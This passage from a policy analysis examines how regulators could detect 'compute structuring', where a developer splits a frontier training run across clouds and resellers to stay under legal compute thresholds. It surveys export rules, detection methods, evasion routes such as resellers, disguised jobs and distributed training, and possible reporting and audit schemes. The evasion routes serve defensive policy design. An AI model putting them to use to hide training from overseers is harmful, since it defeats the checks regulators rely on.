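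The Financial Times reported on November 26 that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the new license list. If so, ordinary customers there are also waiting for chips, at least until BIS starts granting licenses. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centers in the country will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those disclosures could give the Malaysian government a better count of the country's AI hardware than it has had.

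### Arguments for and against

The case for the rule is that the older controls made little sense without it. If the United States won't sell a chip to a Chinese company because of what the company might do with it, the risk is much the same when the company uses the chip over the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies. BIS says the rule aligns remote access with the controls on physical shipments.

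An operator that rents out a chip remotely can cut off access in minutes, meter its use and keep records for an investigator, but it can do none of this with a chip it has sold to a Chinese data center. Renting with good checks is arguably safer than a ban that encourages smuggling. Under the licensing system, BIS could approve a rental on condition that the operator reports the customer's usage, but the published material does not show whether BIS intends to.

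American policy on chip sales to China complicates the argument. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) allows some chip exports to China if, among other conditions, the recipient screens its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. The administration has also allowed exports of Nvidia's H200, though Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing has blocked its import. If an American company may sell H200s to a Chinese company, it is harder to explain why the Chinese company should need special permission to rent 758 of them in Singapore. The best answer is that the sale and the rental both now need a license, so the government can see and limit each.

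Critics worry that these measures would hurt American industry. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* argues that the Remote Access Security Act and a related bill would probably restrict adversaries' ability to develop military and AI technology but also limit AI development in the United States. Holland & Knight expects a significant new compliance burden throughout the chip and AI supply chain. As with the January 2024 proposal, these burdens would fall partly on customers who are not the target.

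The disagreement depends mostly on whether Chinese developers can replace the chips they lose. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on remote access would have a major effect on the large pre-training runs needed for flagship models. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the shift could make China's AI industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips than developers that also train on Chinese hardware. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems built around its Ascend processors. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether such systems can sustain long training runs.

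## Adding up use across accounts, resellers and providers

A supplier can count its chip-hours correctly, know who its customer is, and still miss a large training run if the developer also rents from other suppliers. The November 2026 export rule adds up capacity across one operator's linked data centers but not across unrelated operators. Morrison Foerster calls how the rule adds up capacity a key issue for industry comment, and companies can comment until January 19, 2027. The laws with training thresholds count all the compute used to develop a model, but they rely on the developer to add it up.

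### One run, three records

Suppose a developer trains a model over 90 days on H100 chips from three sources. It rents some directly from cloud A, some from a reseller that leases from cloud A, and the rest from another reseller that leases from cloud B. The table uses 35% utilization and $3 per chip-hour, as before.

| Source | FLOP | Chip-hours | Cost | Name in the cloud's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
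| Cloud A, directly | 4 × 10^25 | 32 million | $96 million | The developer |
| First reseller, on cloud A | 3.5 × 10^25 | 28 million | $84 million | First reseller |
| Second reseller, on cloud B | 3 × 10^25 | 24 million | $72 million | Second reseller |
| Total | 1.05 × 10^26 | 84 million | $252 million | No record |

The total exceeds the 10^26-operation threshold in the California and New York laws, but no single record comes close to it. Cloud A supplied 7.5 × 10^25 operations under two names, so even if it learned who was behind the first reseller, it would see a customer well below the threshold. Each of the three records exceeds the European Union's 10^25 threshold on its own, so for a run of this size, adding them up matters mainly for the American laws.

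If the developer split the work among three suppliers to keep each record small, this is compute structuring. But it may have done so because no single supplier had 39,000 chips free, and the records would look the same either way.

An analyst can also get the total wrong. If both clouds and both resellers report their hours and the analyst adds up all the reports, the resold hours count twice and the total comes to 1.7 × 10^26. To prevent this, every report on a lease needs to include the same identifier for it. The total also depends on the utilization estimate. At 33%, the total without double counting falls to 9.9 × 10^25. The sum also covers everything the developer ran, so if a quarter of the hours went to experiments, the model itself took about 7.9 × 10^25, which is under the threshold.

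### How Seferis and Fist would find it

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, set out a method for finding divided runs. Fist also co-wrote "Governing Through the Cloud", and the method builds on its account of what providers can record. It rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a frontier model.
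- Those companies can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and energy use without looking at the customer's code or data.
- They can check who their customers are.
- They can report large jobs, and the customers behind them, to each other or to a central body.
- A developer wants its new model within about 18 months. About 100 days is typical.

The last assumption sets the method's goal. Seferis and Fist would count a hidden run as "effectively safe" if the developer could avoid detection only by taking three years or more, because the leading models would be more advanced by then. They don't expect to make hidden runs impossible.

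A provider first sorts its jobs. It asks the customer what each job is for and, if the answer is training, accepts it. Otherwise it compares the job with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and the bandwidth between servers, since servers training one model together have to exchange a lot of data. A job above all three counts as training, a job above one or two as "potentially training", and a job below all three as something else. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the total-operations threshold at 10^24 to detect the parts of a divided run.

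The threshold of 10^24 operations covers many jobs. The method counts a job's theoretical operations, and if a provider calculates these from the chips' peak speed, an H100 job reaches the threshold after about 280,000 chip-hours, which cost around $840,000.

Next, the method looks at all of one customer's jobs that might be training. It adds up the jobs that ran one after another, separately adds up those that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, and then combines the two groups. If the combined operations or the combined rate is over its limit, the customer goes on a list for inspection. The rate limit is low enough that a developer who stayed under it would need three to four years to train a frontier model.

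Spreading 10^26 operations over three years gives a rate limit of about 10^18 FLOP/s, or roughly 3,000 H100s at 35% utilization. In the example, each of the three purchases is more than three times that limit, so both clouds would flag their customers without knowing about the other's. Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate the rate as well as the total, because a high rate is visible long before a large total builds up.

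But two of the three flags would be in a reseller's name. The method searches by customer identity, so unless the resellers disclose their customer, a central body would see three unrelated companies and have no reason to add up their use. It might also combine the use of separate clients, because a reseller that serves one client after another looks like a single customer with a long series of jobs.

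Seferis and Fist work through possible scenarios and argue that the method would catch nearly all of them. They did not test it on any cloud company's records, and nobody knows how many honest customers it would flag or how a provider should set the limit on data exchange. They accept extra false alarms because, they argue, few companies can afford frontier training and an unnecessary inspection does little harm. This is reasonable for the largest developers but less so for a company that spent $840,000 on a weather model.

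### Telling training from other work

The method works only if a provider can recognize a training job that a customer has described as something else. Seferis and Fist argue that a customer can add activity to disguise a job but can't remove the operations and data traffic that training needs. Their sorting step therefore doesn't have to classify jobs precisely, though more precision would reduce false alarms.

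Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested a way to detect AI training from chip readings. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip and took nine readings every second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. The chips already produce these readings, so collecting them doesn't slow the customer's work or expose its data. Software trained on the readings distinguished AI training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly labeled 3.06% of the other work as training.

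One reason to expect good results is that training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it, as the parameter formula implies, and so uses more energy. Rahman and Tajdari also disguised some of the training jobs to test the software. When a job used several chips in one server, the software still recognized it at least 99.6% of the time. For the hardest disguises, which were of kinds new to the software, the rate fell to between 43% and 87%.

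The test's main weakness is its small scale. The jobs used about 117 chip-hours in total, and none ran on more than eight chips, while the run in the example took 84 million chip-hours on 39,000 chips. Rahman and Tajdari also ran all the jobs themselves, as in the earlier studies that Heim and colleagues warned about. If the error rate held for real customers, a provider with 1,000 large jobs that were not training would wrongly flag about 31 of them. The provider could set the software to flag fewer jobs, but it would then miss more training. A regulator would probably prefer to catch more training and accept more false flags.

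The readings also have to be genuine. A cloud customer would find it hard to alter them because the cloud company controls the machines. A developer that owns its data center could alter them, and Rahman and Tajdari conclude that such cases need chips with built-in protection against tampering.

### Whether the assumptions still hold

The assumption that there are fewer than ten capable providers was already close to its limit in 2024, when Heim and colleagues named nine of the largest operators. Some of these, like Meta, mainly supplied themselves. CoreWeave and SpaceX now also rent computing to leading AI developers, which brings the count to eleven. Seferis and Fist say the exact number isn't important, which is probably true when one company hosts a whole frontier run.

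More suppliers could host part of a divided run than could host all of it. The smallest purchase in the example needs about 11,000 H100s for 90 days. The largest of EuroHPC's AI supercomputers are planned to have more than twice that many processors, and Moonshot reportedly discussed clusters of 8,000 or more chips with at least one European data center. Resellers also hold records of use. A central body that collected data only from the biggest clouds would therefore miss some parts of the run.

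Heim and colleagues offer a more reassuring argument. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so if lawmakers set a threshold just above current models, a developer would have to split the next run among more than ten suppliers to stay under the threshold at each. This argument holds for runs far above the threshold, such as Grok 4, which took 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate and would have needed at least six suppliers. But a run only slightly over the threshold, like the one in the example, could be split between just two.

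Seferis and Fist also expected training across distant sites to stay difficult. After every step, servers training a model together normally exchange about as much data as the model contains, so developers put them in one place on a fast network. The experiments Seferis and Fist considered had cut this traffic about 500-fold, but only for models of up to a billion parameters, on four servers. Startups have since trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that the sites training INTELLECT-1 over the internet exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. It concludes that dividing a run among suppliers working in parallel has become significantly more feasible, but expresses uncertainty about how likely anyone is to try.

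A model with 10 billion parameters is still far smaller than the leading ones, but the change affects what a monitor has to watch for. Suppose several sites trained a model of 400 billion parameters and exchanged a full copy every 38 minutes for 90 days. In 16-bit numbers, each copy would be 0.8 terabytes, and the total would be about 2.7 petabytes. Cloud companies already meter data going in and out, so they would have a record of the total, but an engineer glancing at the network might see nothing unusual. A monitor should therefore look at traffic over weeks. Seferis and Fist point out that a normal training run has little reason to exchange data with the outside world, so regular outside traffic from a large training job is worth asking about. The provider would see the address at the other end, but only the company that runs that machine would know who was renting it.

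Seferis and Fist admit that their method would fail if the separate parts of a training run needed almost no contact with each other. Nobody has shown that a frontier model can be trained this way. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers what governments could do if training across small, unmonitored clusters became practical. They could limit the memory of such clusters, or start monitoring at a smaller cluster size, which would be more intrusive. Internet service providers could look for suspicious transfers, though a competent adversary might avoid detection, and intelligence agencies could search for such projects directly. All of these measures go well beyond checking a cloud company's usage records.

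*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also gives the strongest skeptical view, Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of the infrastructure, which is unrealistic at best. If training across ordinary connections keeps improving, governments could lose the ability to detect frontier runs within a decade. Mueller's argument is good against any claim that monitors could find every run, but weaker against a rule that covers only the largest runs, which still depend on thousands of scarce chips that somebody has to rent out.

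Better methods are also weakening the 18-month assumption. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that these methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years. Delaying a developer by three years therefore gives less protection than it seems to, unless regulators keep lowering the thresholds, which would mean checking more customers.

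### What happened when banks had to add

Banking law has dealt with the same problem for much longer. American banks have for decades had to report cash transactions above $10,000. A bank must count smaller transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. Because the rule includes transactions made on someone's behalf, it covers a person who acts through another account holder. A rule for resellers would need to do the same.

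Each bank adds up only what passes through its own branches, but the reports go to a single unit of the Treasury Department, where investigators can connect reports from different banks. Banks also report suspicious transactions below the threshold. Since 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act has legally protected banks that share information with each other about suspected money laundering. It also lets investigators ask banks to search their records for a particular person.

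The results are mixed. Evasion grew after the 1985 penalty that Egan and Heim describe, and Congress made structuring a crime in 1986. Banks filed about 20.8 million cash reports in fiscal year 2023, the great majority of them about ordinary business. In 2017, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that the Internal Revenue Service had enforced the structuring laws mainly against people whose money came from legal sources. Congress restricted seizures of such money in 2019. None of this shows how much structuring banks miss.

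A compute rule should produce far fewer reports. A provider with 100,000 H100s has at most 876 million chip-hours to sell in a year. At 35% utilization, at most about 1,090 customers could each use 10^24 FLOP, and at most 109 could each use 10^25. The actual numbers would be lower because a few customers take most of the capacity. The banks' one-day window would be too short for training, which lasts months, so a compute rule might add up 18 months of use to match Seferis and Fist's assumption. The inspector general's finding also applies to compute, since dividing use into smaller pieces is weak evidence of wrongdoing when there are ordinary reasons to do it.

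### Who could do the adding

Researchers have proposed several ways to produce the missing total.

| Response | Who runs it | What it shows | False alarms | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared register of end users | Government agency | End user, parent company, chips and dates for each large lease | Many, since a lease doesn't show what the chips did | Needs a new law; partial precedent in export licensing |
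| Reports above a lower trigger | Providers and resellers report to a regulator | Customer and hours, above a set amount | Many at 10^24, far fewer at 10^25 | Data already exists; needs a new law in the United States |
| Privacy-preserving matching | Providers, through a neutral operator | Only totals that cross a threshold | Some, from mistaken matches | Proposed, with no agreed design |
| Audits of developers' records | Regulator or independent auditor | Every job, supplier and model at one developer | Few | Methods exist; legal power is mostly missing |
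| Verification built into chips | Chipmakers, with regulators | Protected records of what each chip computed | Unknown | Years away |

#### A register of end users

A register would show the three purchases in the example together if every supplier entered the same name for the developer. A shared code would be more reliable than company names, because spellings vary and names change after mergers. Financial regulators already use one, the 20-character Legal Entity Identifier. The main burden on suppliers would be finding out who their resellers' customers are.

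One part of US export control already requires a list of this kind. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, exporters must tell BIS which remote users the recipient of the chips intends to serve, if those users are located in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places. But the list covers only intended users, so it would not show how much computing anyone used.

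*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry of chips as part of a system that could pause large training runs by international agreement. Inspectors could check this registry against a list of users. If a supplier owns 100,000 chips but its entries in the user list account for only half of the chips' hours, an inspector can ask about the other half.

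The register would show who is building large models and where, so spies would target it. Cloud companies could also use it to approach their rivals' customers, which is a reason to let only the agency read it.

#### Reports above a lower trigger

A provider could instead report any customer that passes a tenth or a hundredth of the legal threshold. If the legal threshold is 10^26 and the reporting trigger is 10^25, a developer would need more than ten suppliers to exceed the threshold without being reported. If the trigger is 10^24, it would need more than a hundred. All three purchases in the example would be reported under either trigger, and the regulator could add them up if the resellers named their customer.

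Reviews would cost a provider little relative to its revenue. A provider with 100,000 H100s that had to review 1,090 customers would spend $4.9 million, at $4,500 per customer, the top of the range that banks reported. Renting out its chips at $3 an hour each would bring in about $2.6 billion a year.

Heim and colleagues prefer that a provider report only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This protects customers' privacy better, but it fails in the example, where each supplier sees an ordinary customer under the threshold and has no grounds for suspicion. Automatic reports at a fixed trigger are the better choice for this purpose, if they contain little more than a name and a number of hours.

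Usage logs also have the clearest legal footing in the United States. Lu concludes that the government can probably require providers to disclose routine usage data, but that requiring their opinion of what a model could do, or access to encrypted data, would raise constitutional problems. Lu also warns that a provider that monitors customers only because the government told it to may count as the government's agent, making it subject to the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches. Usage logs carry less of this risk because providers already keep them for billing. The Cloud Security Act would permit only voluntary reports of suspected misuse, so Congress would have to go further to require routine usage reports.

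A national regulator would still miss suppliers abroad. Heim and colleagues suggest that American providers could report a foreign customer to the allied government where that customer is based, in return for some exchange of information. If cloud B were in a country without such an agreement, the American total would be only 7.5 × 10^25.

#### Matching between providers

Providers could find a customer's total use without showing one another their customer lists. Each would turn its customers' identifiers into codes, and a neutral operator would match the codes, add up the hours and reveal only the totals above a threshold. Seferis and Fist suggest using identifiers in place of legal names. Heim and colleagues call for a technical framework for such exchanges but do not design one.

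Simple codes would do little to hide customers' identities. There are so few large AI customers that anyone who knew how to produce the codes could try every likely name and see which ones matched, so the system would need stronger cryptography. Exact matching would also fail if a developer rented from one supplier through a subsidiary and from another under its own name. The operator can match only the identities it receives, so if cloud B submits the second reseller's code, the match fails, just as it would with names.

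Heim and colleagues found that cloud companies already exchange information with others to prevent fraud. Sharing usage data is more sensitive because it shows how much business a rival does with each customer, and Heim and colleagues warn about the antitrust implications. A neutral operator that returns only totals would reduce this risk. The companies' lawyers probably wouldn't agree without legal protection like the banks have. Matching makes most sense between countries whose governments won't give each other full records.

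#### Auditing the developer

Only the developer has all the records. An auditor could compare its job logs with each supplier's statements and check the result against the number of parameters and training tokens. Of the five responses, only an audit can reliably show which hours went into one model. It would also separate out the experiments that inflate a total. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare such log reviews to tax audits, in which an agency checks a past year's accounts.

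Audits involve very sensitive information, but competition law is a smaller concern because the information goes to an auditor and not to a competitor. The cost would fall on the few developers that a regulator had reason to examine. An auditor who has only the developer's own list of suppliers could miss one, particularly if credits paid for the computing and no money changed hands, so the auditor also needs reports from suppliers to check the list against. The legislatures of California and New York would first have to require developers to keep a record of their compute.

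#### Verification in chips

Some chips could eventually produce a protected record of their own work. Nvidia's H100 already has a secure area that can prove to an outsider what software ran in it without revealing the data. Heim and colleagues note that researchers have barely begun to adapt this for auditing training, and that nobody has fully validated it in commercial use. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that the remaining hardware work would take two to four years. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe chips that would stop after a set number of operations, but acknowledge that many such mechanisms aren't ready.

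Recording use on the chip itself would help most with developers that own their data centers, where no outside supplier keeps a log. It would also be the most expensive option, since chipmakers would have to change their designs. Older chips without the feature would stay in use for years, and someone would still have to add up the records from different chips and link them to one model. A chip that enforced a limit by itself could also shut down an honest customer's run, and the customer would have no one to explain the run to.

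A government that wanted a usable total soon could combine two of these responses. Suppliers and resellers would report end users who had used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the regulator would audit developers whose combined reported use came near 10^26 FLOP.

### What should follow a flag

The California and New York laws don't forbid using a lot of compute, and dividing a run among suppliers doesn't by itself break either law. After a flag for heavy compute use, the question is therefore whether the developer has recognized that the law applies to it.

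The first response should be an inquiry, normally by the regulator, since it alone would have all the reports. In the example, it would ask the two resellers to confirm who their customer is, then ask the developer which hours went into which model. The developer would need a few weeks to collect its logs. Banks can't tell customers that they have reported them, because a criminal could move the money within hours. A developer using 39,000 chips can't move them so easily, so secrecy matters less. A supplier that finds a flag itself should also ask its customer, and pass the matter on if the answer doesn't match the usage log.

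If the developer refuses to answer, or its figures conflict with the suppliers', the regulator should open a formal case and require an audit. The November export rule offers a stricter model. National Law Review explains that a hardware seller that can't resolve a red flag must presume the worst. That works for a sale that has not happened yet, but it would be harsh for a run in progress, where the explanation will usually be poor record keeping.

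Suspension is technically easy but expensive. The roughly 15,000 chips that the developer rents directly cost about $1.1 million a day, and it would have to keep paying for them or lose them while it waited. The developer could later restart from a saved copy of the model, so it would lose time but not the whole run. Suspension makes sense when a customer has given a false identity, when a specific law forbids the supplier from serving it, or when a regulator has evidence of a serious danger. Except in the first two cases, the regulator should decide, since a cloud company may own part of the developer or of its rival. Heim and colleagues also want any power to suspend customers to come with a right of appeal.

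Most flags should end in clearance, and the regulator should record why so that the developer doesn't face the same questions every quarter. The record might state that the developer used 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP in total, of which 7.9 × 10^25 went into its largest model, and list the logs that support those figures. If the developer then used another 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train that model further, the model's total would pass 10^26 and the regulator would have to reopen the file.
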